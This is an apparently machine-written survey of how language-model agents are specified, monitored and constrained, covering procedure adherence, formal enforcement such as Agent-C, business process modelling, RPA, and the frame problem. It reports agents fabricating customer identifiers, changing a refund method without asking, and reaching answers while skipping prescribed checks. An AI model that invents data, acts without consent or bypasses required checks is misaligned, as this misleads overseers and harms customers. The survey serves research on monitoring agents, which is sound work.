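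The problem was much larger than average in one domain, verifying business customers. With the whole procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers there were ungrounded. Releasing the steps separately cut this to between 0% and 8%, but the effect on useful work varied by model. Out of 90 tasks, Kimi's correct answers from adherent trials rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's went from 37 to 35, while its total correct answers fell from 73 to 35, almost all of the drop coming from answers it had reached without following the procedure.

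The design itself produces part of the improvement in adherence. When the server withholds the middle steps, a model can hardly finish without going through them, and the tool calls it makes along the way raise its adherence score. The design doesn't guarantee the whole effect, since a model could report a step as finished without calling its tool. But the step-by-step condition also included extra instructions, such as how to treat empty results, and the researchers had debugged the procedures using records from that condition alone.

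The result also depends on the threshold for adherence. If adherence means calling every expected tool, releasing steps separately lowers it from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. This reversal is not conclusive either, because for some branching procedures Schabert and Peters inferred the expected tools from successful runs with the whole procedure, which favours that condition. Inferring them from successful step-by-step runs favoured step-by-step release by a similar margin. SOP-Bench doesn't record which tools each task requires, so its data cannot show whether releasing steps separately improves adherence for the capable models. Ministral's ungrounded answers decreased under every definition the researchers tried.

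### Faithful runs to wrong answers

Schabert and Peters excluded a fourteenth domain, warehouse inspection, because one of its tools was faulty. The tool was supposed to check whether a package's barcode matched the order, but it returned an answer based on whether the order number was even. This answer disagreed with the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek received the procedure step by step, it followed the steps faithfully in every trial and got 45% of the answers right. When it had the whole procedure in its prompt, it got 57% right, because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the task data.

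The researchers take this as a warning that accuracy can mislead when nobody can inspect the steps, and the step records helped them find the fault. But the agent that did not follow the procedure was also right more often than the agent that followed it. All of the latter's wrong answers would have passed a specification that only required the prescribed calls.

Sometimes the procedure is wrong. In an early version of the customer-service procedure, the rule for escalating a complaint came before the rule for marking it resolved, so the model could escalate a complaint that should have been marked resolved. Releasing the steps separately lowered accuracy by 14 points. A program that revised procedures using the step records swapped the two rules, and the drop in accuracy shrank to 4 points.

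A model that sees the whole procedure can sometimes notice and correct such mistakes. It can also look ahead, which probably explains why splitting a procedure into separate steps caused the largest loss, about 22 points, in a video-classification procedure with many branches. Human organisations face the same trade-off, since strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist.

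### What Agent-C guarantees

Agent-C, the enforcement system of Kamath and colleagues, offers a mathematical proof about the agent's tool calls, which is stronger than a high adherence score. It translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the session could still end in a way that satisfies the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Agent-C can back up to part of a call with open models, but has to prompt closed models again. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

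Kamath and colleagues prove that if some continuation of a trace could satisfy every rule, this remains true after any call that Agent-C lets through. They also prove that every session that ends normally satisfies every rule. This second result does not cover sessions that end in error because a duty is still outstanding.

The proofs assume that lookups into the shop's database are accurate and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. They also take the specification as given, so a rule that misstates the policy is enforced as perfectly as a correct one. The proofs cover only tool calls, so an agent under Agent-C could still tell a customer that an 11 p.m. flight leaves at 5 p.m.

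The proofs also don't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. An agent that never calls a tool can't break a rule about what must happen before a refund. With Agent-C on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of τ-bench's retail tasks but only 43.5% of its airline tasks, and GPT-5 completed 73.6% and 42.8%. More than half of the airline sessions therefore failed without breaking any formal rules. Both models completed slightly fewer tasks within policy without Agent-C, so enforcement did not cause these failures.

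The guarantee is most valuable against hostile users. In 17 retail scenarios where the user wanted something forbidden, Sonnet carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. This protection can be quick to set up if a written policy already exists. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a newer enforcement system, reports that formalizing the policies took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policies and checking generated rules.

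### Does blocking unsafe actions prevent useful work?

Dantas and colleagues surveyed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent behaviour, searching six databases in May 2026. They call the "verifier tax" the most consequential finding. In one study, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The review attributes this to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes.

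*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the original study, supports a much weaker conclusion. It tested two small open models on τ-bench, and the 94% comes from one of them on the retail tasks. The checker was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, so the study did not test a formal monitor. More importantly, the agents rarely completed tasks safely even without a checker.

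| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed, policy checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed safely, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

In these figures, enforcement does not reduce the rate of safe success, although Dantas and colleagues say in their summary that it does. Blocking doesn't explain the unsafe behaviour either. The most common violation in all four settings, and nearly the only one in retail, was inventing an identifier, and agents also did this without a checker. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, GPT-OSS-20B, running without a checker, looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted the lookup, and the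 session counted as a success.

The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the study's audit, in which a separate program found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions. A checker that caught nearly every violation should not have let so many through. The increase in computation is clearer, since the checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They give the verifier tax their lowest certainty rating, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Six of their other eight main claims get the same rating, including the claim that temporal-logic enforcement achieves 100% conformance in narrow domains. They cite two other benchmarks that also showed a gap between safe actions and safe completion, but the closer match did not involve blocking.

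Other experiments show that blocking can work without greatly reducing task completion. Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark unrelated to SOP-Bench. The contracts raised correct blocking of forbidden tasks from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell from 91% to 90%. A language model judging each call also reached 98%, but completion of permitted tasks fell to 24% because it blocked so many legitimate calls. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks that increased task success because they stopped forbidden changes that would have left the database in a state the agent could not repair.

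AgentLTL's live checks reduced accuracy more, probably because they enforced a whole sequence of steps. The feedback an agent gets after a blocked call may also matter. Xiao and colleagues' monitor reports the violated rule and, where possible, the call that the agent should make first. None of these experiments varied only one of these factors, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### When the procedure is part of the result

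Whether a skipped step matters depends on its purpose. In an audit report, the auditor tells investors that somebody examined the accounts. An auditor who skips the examination and correctly guesses that the accounts are sound has still issued a false report. Checks on business customers also have to be carried out if a bank must show a regulator what it looked up. Kimi's 34 ungrounded correct answers in that domain would be of little use to such a bank. In work like this, the client is paying partly for the trace, which a formal specification can describe.

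Clinical checks have a different justification. A nurse confirms a patient's identity before a blood transfusion because mix-ups are rare but can be fatal. Most transfusions would go well without the check, so a good outcome for one patient is weak evidence that skipping it was safe. The hospital has good reason to require the check every time, even though its only purpose is to prevent mix-ups. The refund desk's identity check is similar, and it also protects an account holder who may not be part of the conversation. Asking before changing a customer's refund method matters instead because the choice belongs to the customer, even if they would have said yes.

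No one has a similar interest in the order in which an agent opens files while looking for a bug, so for such work it makes more sense to specify the result and forbid a few dangerous actions.

Even in an audit, an agent can call the right tools without doing the check. Schabert and Peters' adherence measure ignores the arguments of each call and whether the model used the result. An agent could look up a company's owners, receive a warning and approve the company anyway, and the trial would still count as adherent. A stricter rule could require a rejection after every such warning. But it is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a supplier's invoices all fall just below the approval limit, unless somebody has already thought of that pattern.

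## What did business process modelling and robotic process automation show about writing work down?

Companies were writing down office work for machines to run or check long before language-model agents existed. Business process management, the field that studies how organisations coordinate recurring work, developed two main ways to do this. One is a flowchart, which shows the sequences of steps a process may follow. The other is a list of constraints, which rules out particular mistakes and allows any sequence that avoids them.

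### Flowcharts and constraint lists

Many companies draw their flowcharts in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which uses boxes for activities, diamonds for decisions and arrows for order. Researchers can give such a diagram an exact meaning by translating it into a Petri net, which consists of places that can hold tokens and transitions that represent activities. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to.

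Suppose a shop has to pack an order and print an invoice before shipping. In a Petri net of this process, receiving the order puts one token in front of "pack" and another in front of "print". The two activities can happen in either order, but "ship" cannot happen until both have produced a token. To represent a choice, the designer puts a single token in front of two activities, and whichever happens first uses it up. The net defines which sequences of activities are allowed, and a program can check the recorded trace of an actual order by replaying it on the net.

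DECLARE, the constraint language on which AgentLTL's score is based, allows any run that breaks no constraint, whereas a flowchart allows only the paths drawn in it. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) credits the language to Pesic and van der Aalst and calls its models "open" for this reason. The designer fills in templates such as "response", which requires activity b to follow activity a. Each template has its own symbol, so analysts can use it without reading temporal logic. According to *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021), this approach suits work that varies too much for step-by-step instructions, and it lets the user, rather than the software, decide what to do next.

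De Giacomo and colleagues' paper on monitoring illustrates DECLARE with part of a ticket-booking process. Customers may pay only once, and anyone who pays must also accept the regulations, either before or after paying. Nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. The table adds a rule that nobody gets a ticket before paying, and compares these rules with a flowchart that allows only one route, which is to accept the regulations, pay and then get the ticket.

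| Run | Flowchart | Constraint list |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, pay, get ticket | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay, accept, get ticket | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Accept, pay, cancel | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Accept, pay, get ticket, cancel | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cancel, accept, pay | Forbidden | Allowed |

Cancellation is the exception in this process. To add it to the flowchart, the designer has to draw a branch at every point where a customer might cancel, whereas the constraint list needs only one rule. But in the last row, a customer who has already cancelled can still pay, and can then never get a ticket. No manager would want this, but the list permits it because nobody thought to forbid it. Omissions therefore tend to make a flowchart unsound, because it rejects correct runs, and a constraint list incomplete, because it accepts incorrect ones.

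Constraints can also combine in ways that are hard to see. In an example from *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models* (2015), activity F must happen exactly once, and every C must have an F after it. Together these rules forbid C once F has happened, though this isn't written in either rule. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (2026) describes a different problem, caused by repetition. DECLARE constraints apply to the whole trace, so if one trace covers a customer's bookings for a year, collecting a ticket in March would make cancelling a different booking in June a violation.

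### Bots that replay clicks

Robotic process automation (RPA) replays scripted steps through the same screens that employees use. A developer specifies where the bot should click, which fields it should copy and which rules it should follow to choose between branches. A company can automate work in old software this way without rebuilding the software.

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with managers who had led RPA projects and describes two cases. In one, a hospital spent about 18 months on a billing bot that handled two narrow workflows, involving one insurer and one department, and saved about a fifth of one full-time job. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot, so the hospital eventually built a direct software connection for it. Managers still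 had to review its output.

The other case was a large business-to-business company that wanted to automate its invoice processing. It paid $150,000 to a vendor and $100,000 to consultants, and deployment took over a year. The bot was 60% accurate at first and reached 95% after six months of fixes. Five employees working with the bot could then do what had taken 20. Two people monitored it continuously, because one wrong invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Despite the savings, the company decided not to automate anything else this way. One of the main difficulties had been defining the workflow accurately.

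A single manager estimated that only about half of the other workflows the company wanted to automate seemed feasible. The estimate covers only those workflows, so it doesn't show what share of office work suits a script. Wornow and colleagues were also proposing a replacement for RPA, so they had a reason to highlight its problems.

The wider literature is more favourable but not much more precise. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a systematic review, lists 13 publications that stress low costs or high returns. One of the 13 also warns that maintenance can be expensive and that bots work poorly when interfaces change. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) cites two works from 2021 for the claim that organisations very often spend more time maintaining bots than automating new processes. Interface changes break bots,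 but there is little good evidence on how much this typically costs.

The claim that 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail is poor evidence about how much work can be scripted. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) repeats it from an earlier paper, while *A framework for implementing robotic process automation* gives "up to 50%" and cites a 2019 paper by Huang and Vasarhelyi. The figure probably originated with Ernst & Young, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects. A thesis by Malhotra also cites an Ernst & Young study when it discusses what followed the initial hype. Neither of the first two papers defines failure where it quotes the figure, which could cover anything from a late project to an abandoned one.

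Even a perfectly reliable bot can handle only the exceptions that somebody told its developer about. *Hybrid Approach to Automation, RPA and Machine Learning* (2018) observes that many organisations don't understand their own processes well enough to build such bots, especially the exceptions, shortcuts and bypasses. Watching people work can supply some of the missing detail. Wornow and colleagues had GPT-4 write instructions for 30 web tasks. Given only a description of each task, its instructions were good enough to complete 60% of the tasks. With screenshots and a log of a person's clicks and keystrokes, this rose to 93%. But a recording of one successful run doesn't show what the person would have done if something had gone wrong.

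### The overdue invoice

In 1979 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied an accounting office at a large corporation. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes the office's written procedure, which had seven steps. The purchasing office sent out copies of an order, and accounting filed one. The receiving department marked off the goods as they arrived. When the supplier's invoice came, a clerk matched it with the order and the receiving record, checked prices, quantities and tax, started the payment, and filed everything together.

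An overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the files showed payment for only items 3 and 8. The supplier, however, said paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the account. The clerk and her supervisor searched the files for a payment for the other four items. Then the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of a longer invoice, and that its $117 tax didn't match the price of item 8 alone. The missing first page must have listed the other four items, so the company had already paid for them. The supervisor told her to call the supplier and offer payment for items 6 and 7 in return for the missing page.

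The seven steps don't include using the tax to work out what was on a lost page. The office then paid as if its records were complete and filled in the missing documents afterwards. A monitor that enforced the steps in order would have blocked the payment, because the clerk never had all three documents to match. A "response" constraint, requiring a complete file at some point after each payment, would have allowed it. Suchman concluded that office procedures describe what the work should produce more than how to produce it. Her study covers a single episode, and she presented it as suggestive, but it records in unusual detail how people use a written procedure.

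Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) made the argument more general. Her main case study was a photocopier with a computerized help system, whose designers had assumed that users' actions follow from underlying plans. She argued that people use a plan as a resource, along with everything else they can see, and that the plan neither determines what they do nor fully describes it afterwards. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at the terrain too.

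The best-known reply came from the cognitive scientists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon. According to their paper *Situated Action*, a system that manipulates symbols can also take in information from its surroundings, update its memory and act on the result. A program can therefore also respond to circumstances.

This reply weakens Suchman's case against automation, but it doesn't show that the written procedure was a complete specification. In 1983 she wrote that fully automating such office work was neither possible nor desirable. Today an agent with access to the files and an email account could plausibly find the missing page. But it would use the seven steps as the clerk did, as a description of the file it had to end up with.

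### Case management

Process designers use a method called case management for work of this kind. *Large Language Models can accomplish Business Process Management Tasks* (2023) notes that the order of steps in knowledge-intensive work cannot always be fixed beforehand. Case management software therefore gives the worker a file of documents, a set of available tasks and some milestones. Rules may make a task available only after a certain event, but the worker chooses what to do and can often add tasks. The Object Management Group, the standards body behind BPMN, published a notation for case management models in 2014.

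For the overdue invoice, the available tasks might include searching the payment files and calling the supplier. One milestone might be "history of the order established", and the case could close only once the file was complete. A program can check whether the file contains the required documents, but a person has to decide whether they explain the order's history. Case management helps by not forcing that decision into a formal sequence, though it doesn't formalize the decision.

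### Frames for autonomous agents

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers, adapts these ideas to agents. It proposes "framed agency", in which an agent makes its own decisions within an explicit set of rules, called a frame. Operational frames specify how the agent should carry out the work, while normative frames set rules for what it must or must not do.

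In their example, an agent has to reject student assignments that arrive after the deadline. An operational frame tells it to look up the student's name and ID, record them in a database and email the student. The manifesto suggests replacing these three instructions with one prohibition: the agent must not delete a rejected assignment without informing the student. This is meant to let the agent choose the order of the steps, but it actually removes two duties. An agent that keeps the assignment and never contacts the student obeys the prohibition, and so does one that never records the rejection. A designer who only wanted to free the order could write

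G(reject → F record) ∧ G(reject → F email)

which requires both actions and leaves their order open. The mistake resembles the gap in the booking rules, since it is easy to drop a requirement when replacing a script with a looser rule.

An agent can also follow every rule of a process and still defeat its purpose. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with travel expenses. The traveller labels each claim as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims, while a manager decides on internal ones. The process cannot verify the label, so a traveller who only wants approval can label well-documented claims as customer-facing and poorly documented ones as internal without breaking any rule.

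De Giacomo and colleagues formalize each agent's goal and its strategy, a function that maps the history so far to the agent's next action. Their guardrail raises an alarm when no permitted strategy could have produced the agent's actions, and it identifies the action that caused the breach. Building the guardrail can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, but running it takes time proportional to the length of the trace. In one example, a small process with seven kinds of event needs 18 formulas.

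The formulas still don't cover the difficult judgments. The model takes as given whether the documentation is good. The manager's goal allows either decision, because the designers trust the manager to use informal knowledge. The model also has no proposition for whether the trip really involved a customer, so no guardrail built from it can detect a false label.

### Automata from recorded runs

Calvanese and colleagues list writing the frames as an open problem and suggest, as one approach, inferring rules from the traces of well-behaved agents. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested a simpler method on 12 public datasets, using both failed and successful runs. They reduced each step to an activity, such as the name of the tool called, and gave the automaton one state per activity plus a starting state. The automaton has a transition from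 one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in the traces. They removed transitions that occurred only once in a dataset, unless a state had no other transition out of it.

The automata had between 7 and 43 states and took less than a second to build. One automaton could follow all the customer-service runs of four different language models. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its sequence of steps more than the model does, but they built the automaton from the runs of all four models, which weakens the evidence. The automata also helped predict failure. On the dataset with the best result, features based on them separated failed runs from successful ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

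But they would make poor specifications, because each state records only the latest activity. Suppose some sessions call `find_user`, `get_order` and then `issue_refund`, while others start with `get_order` because the customer is only asking about a delivery. The automaton would combine these and accept a session that calls `get_order` and then `issue_refund`, with no identity check. Removing rare transitions may also discard the correct response to a rare exception. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers the behaviour observed in the traces and cannot identify the rules that produced it.

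### Agents that can handle exceptions

A scripted bot may stop working when a button moves, but a language-model agent can often find the button and carry on. This makes RPA's most familiar weakness much less important. However, the agent may still not know what the company would want, as *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) shows with another invoice example.

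In one example, a company's flowchart calls for "invoice clarification" when an invoice doesn't match its purchase order. The company's standard operating procedure accepts price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but a separate policy requires compliance review of every discrepancy involving medical equipment, whatever the amount. An agent that had read only the first two documents could reason correctly and still wrongly approve a preferred supplier's invoice with a €200 discrepancy on a hospital scanner.

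Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose storing each rule as a short text that states when it applies, what to do and why the rule exists. If the company lowers its limit to €100, a single change to the rule then reaches every agent. The company still has maintenance to do, because its rules change much as software requirements do, but it updates rules instead of click paths. Kirchdorfer and colleagues believe the main difficulty is converting existing knowledge into a form agents can use. That may be true of the €250 limit, but Suchman's clerk had no document explaining how to use the tax on an invoice.

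Written rules also vary in clarity. In *BizAgentBench*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 long tasks from the procedures of a large payments company. They kept outdated and conflicting guidance if its date or scope showed which rule applied, but excluded rules whose meaning or applicability they couldn't establish. A benchmark needs definite answers, but the company's employees may have to act on the unclear rules too. The scores therefore measure performance only on work where the researchers could establish what the rules meant and when they applied.

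The benchmark accepts any route that achieves the goal, follows the process rules and leaves protected records unchanged. For example, if an account holds $60 and must always keep at least $20, an agent that spends all $60 fails even if a later refund restores the balance. Claude Opus 5 passed every check in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. They broke a process or protection rule in 4.0% and 5.3% of runs respectively, so they failed mainly by not achieving the goal. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on all three attempts for 40.0% of tasks.

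Zhao and colleagues also tested how much missing information affected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when they gave it the relevant company documents directly, and to 70.0% when the customer's opening message included everything the customer knew about the task. Much of what the agent lacked was therefore information the customer had, which better company documents would not have supplied.

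The two people who monitor the invoice bot may be harder to replace with an agent than the bot's scripts are. An agent can handle more exceptions than a bot, but its mistakes are less predictable, and a wrong invoice costs just as much. Checking consequential actions, such as payments, is still worthwhile even if nobody can write out the whole job.

For those checks, a constraint list suits agents better than a complete flowchart, because several capable models became less accurate when AgentLTL and step-by-step delivery prescribed every step. But DECLARE was designed for human users and leaves the remaining decisions to them. A booking clerk doesn't need a rule against taking money from someone who has already cancelled, but an agent might, given that Kimi redirected a customer's refund without asking. Companies that replace staff with agents will probably have to write down some prohibitions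 that their staff never needed.

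## What happens when a task needs a term that the specification lacks?

A customer asks the refund desk about a kettle that the manufacturer has recalled because its handle can melt. The shop normally pays a refund only after the customer has posted the item back. For a recalled kettle, it would probably want to pay at once and tell the customer to stop using it. If the specification's vocabulary has no proposition for recalls, the monitor will enforce the ordinary rule and report no violation, even though the agent has asked the customer to handle a dangerous appliance.

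### Unknown facts and missing terms

The same harm could occur if the vocabulary did contain "recalled" but nobody had entered this kettle in the recall list. Many databases and planning languages make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated or derivable as false. People reason this way when they see no 3 a.m. train on a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one. A labelling function has a similar effect, because any proposition it leaves out counts as false at that moment.

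This default is cautious for some propositions and careless for others. If the shop has no record that a customer was verified, the monitor assumes they weren't and blocks the refund. If it has no record of a recall, it assumes the kettle is safe. The designer can reverse the second default by requiring a check first:

¬request_return W recall_checked

Now a missing record stops the agent instead of letting it continue. But the designer can write this rule only after thinking of recalls.

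The closed-world assumption doesn't help when the term itself is missing, because the language has nothing to mark as true or false. A planner cannot reach a goal that contains an unknown term, so somebody will notice the problem, but a monitor keeps checking the rules it has, so the missing term may go unnoticed.

### What an action changes

Even with the right terms, a designer has to describe how actions affect the things those terms refer to. *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) lists three classic difficulties with this: the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

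The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. One formula specifies an object's colour after it is painted, and another specifies its position after it is moved. Somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Classical logic lets a program conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out a change of colour when an object is moved.

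The designer could add a "frame axiom" for each thing that an action leaves alone. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, so an agent with 30 tools and 100 properties would need nearly 3,000. A general rule that things stay the same unless something changes them would be much shorter. But the rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems in which a conclusion holds by default but can be withdrawn when an exception turns up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved. In PDDL, a designer lists only what an action changes, and the planner leaves everything else unchanged.

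The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too. At the refund desk, refunding one of two items may bring the order below the minimum for free delivery, so the billing software charges the customer for shipping.

The qualification problem is that an action usually has more preconditions than anyone can list. A refund, for example, needs a verified customer and a paid order. It also needs, among other things, an open card, a working bank system and an account that no court has frozen.

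The three problems affect agents and specifications differently. The frame problem mainly affects planners and agents, which have to predict what an action will do. A monitor can usually check what happened instead, but it still relies on some facts staying true after they are checked. For example, the refund automaton stays in "cleared" after a successful lookup, even if the customer then hands the phone to a flatmate.

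Ramifications make an agent's predictions wrong, and they can also make a specification incomplete. A specification that requires only "the customer has received $40" is still satisfied after the billing software has charged for delivery. τ-bench's comparison of the whole final database would detect that charge if the database records it.

Qualifications are often easier for the agent to handle than for the specification's author. If the card is closed, the refund tool returns an error and the agent can try another method. But the author gets no error message when the rule "refund returns within 30 days" should have had an exception for a customer who was in hospital.

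Language models have also had trouble with all three problems, according to Wu and Liu. They improved the models' answers by having the models write out the state of every object after each action. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 91.3% on questions about the effects of actions in one planning domain, but fell from 80% to 53.3% on questions about the full state in another. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents. Writing out every unchanged fact also brings back the burden of frame axioms, which is manageable for a few crates and trucks but not for a company's records.

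### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers gave the frame problem a broader meaning. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly accurate when it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to reconsider. Checking every fact in its memory would take the robot with the cup far too long if it knew as much as a person. It could check only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. The robot needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the cup's space on the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard.

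Rules for recognizing the context don't obviously solve this. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program would need a broader context to pick out the relevant features of each context, and so on. Fodor argued that anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. Fast search doesn't resolve Fodor's problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but somebody first has to realize that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

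This argument concerned programs that store their beliefs as explicit sentences. A language-model agent doesn't have to pick its beliefs from a list of sentences, and one that reads "the handle went soft" may well think of a recall without being told to. Agents' performance on varied tasks suggests that the problem is no longer a great practical barrier for them, though some philosophers believe it arises for neural networks too.

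Whoever writes a specification still has to choose a finite set of propositions before the work starts, and the monitor can't use anything outside that set, however capable the agent is. Cyc was an early attempt to avoid this limit by writing down a vocabulary broad enough for common sense in general.

Fodor also showed that the choice of terms affects what seems to stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe, since none is a fridgeon any more. The rule that most things stay the same therefore depends on leaving out terms like "fridgeon", and we can't work out which terms to leave out by logic alone.

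### A planner without the right words

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a goal uses a term that the planner lacks. The researchers ran Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent looks for objects and does things such as heating or cleaning them. In one version of the tasks, the goals and the description of the available actions used different words for the same three conditions: "hot" and "heated", "clean" and "washed", "cool" and "chilled".

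| Task | Goal terms in the action model? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a light | Yes | 18 of 18 |
| Put one object somewhere | Yes | 24 of 24 |
| Put two objects somewhere | Yes | 17 of 17 |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | No | 0 of 31 |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | No | 0 of 21 |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | No | 0 of 23 |

The planner solved all 59 tasks for which it had the necessary terms and none of the other 75. It could heat an apple, but no action in its model made anything "hot", so it could not plan for a goal that used that term.

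EvoPlan, the researchers' own system, calls a language model once to match the two sets of words, and rewrites the goal. A language model then proposes plans and uses the errors from a plan-checking program to repair them. With the open model Qwen3-32B, EvoPlan solved 98.5% of the tasks.

The matching step probably accounts for most of the success. Nukapotula and colleagues didn't give Fast Downward the rewritten goals, and the planner solved every task in a related test where the words already matched. The checking program uses the rewritten goal, so if the language model matched a word wrongly, the program could approve a valid plan for the wrong task.

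The missing terms in this experiment were also unusually easy to supply, because the planner already had the concepts under other names. A term like "recalled" would be harder, since it has no synonym in a vocabulary of orders, cards and refunds. A model told to find the closest match might choose "faulty", and the agent would then follow the procedure for broken goods. People also have goals that a planning domain can't express at all.

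EvoPlan also tests what happens when the concept itself is missing. The researchers used recordings of people steering robots along pavements to learn a formula for acceptable movement. It has 17 clauses, one of which requires at least 0.48 metres of clearance at all times. To test such formulas, they altered recordings so that the robot moved badly in various ways, and measured how many the formula rejected. When they removed the signals that describe pedestrians and learned a formula without them, the rejection rate for violations of social distance fell from 90% to 33%. Removing the count of people nearby cut the rate for violations related to crowding from 76% to 36%. The remaining signals could partly replace the missing ones, so the formula still worked and caught some bad behaviour. This makes the problem harder to notice than when a planner finds no plan.

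### Ways to supply a missing term

The simplest remedy is to let users define new predicates, as AgentLTL does. A programmer could write `Recalled(order)` as a short function that looks up the product in a government recall list. This assumes that somebody notices the need for the predicate and that a program can compute the answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for recalls once a recall has caused trouble. Somebody would also notice the need for "the customer is distressed", but a program could not compute it because no database holds the answer.

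A language model can label each message as distressed or not, while a formula checks the order of events, as in TRAC, the auditing system of Alamdari and colleagues. The shop can then do without an exact definition of distress, as long as the model labels messages correctly.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, drop the closed-world assumption, arguing that it doesn't suit a household robot, which sees only part of its surroundings. Their system checks a robot's plan against an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and how they relate. Under the ontology's open-world assumption, a fact that is neither stated nor derivable is unknown. For example, a plan to heat a pot in a microwave is unsafe if the pot is metal. If the pot's material is unknown, the system asks the user and records the answer.

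At the refund desk, the equivalent would be an agent that isn't sure how a customer feels and asks whether the delay has caused serious difficulty. A considerate employee would often do the same. But an ontology can mark distress as unknown only if it already contains the concept. "Open-world" here means that facts may be missing, but the terms needed to state them must already be defined.

Wu and colleagues got their terms from safety documents. A language model drafted each rule and cited the sentences behind it, and a human expert accepted, corrected or rejected the draft. This produced 92 approved rules in two days. The rules covered chemical and food hazards that existing tests of household robots had largely omitted, so reading documents systematically can reveal terms that designers forgot. This method would probably work well for recalls, which governments publish. It would be less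 useful for distress, since staff manuals tell employees to respond to upset customers but seldom explain how to recognize them.

A system can also add terms while it works. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a robot planner called HUME that does this. Given the request "serve me a hot veggie burger at a desk", HUME first translates it into logic:

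∃o, l: burger(o) ∧ veggie(o) ∧ hot(o) ∧ desk(l) ∧ at(o, l)

It then compares the formula with its model of the house. If the model has no burger and no term for "veggie", a language model proposes hypotheses, such as that there is a burger in the fridge and that it is vegetarian, along with a way to test each one. The planner heavily penalizes plans that rely on an untested hypothesis, so it normally schedules the test first. If a test fails, the language model suggests another hypothesis and the planner starts again.

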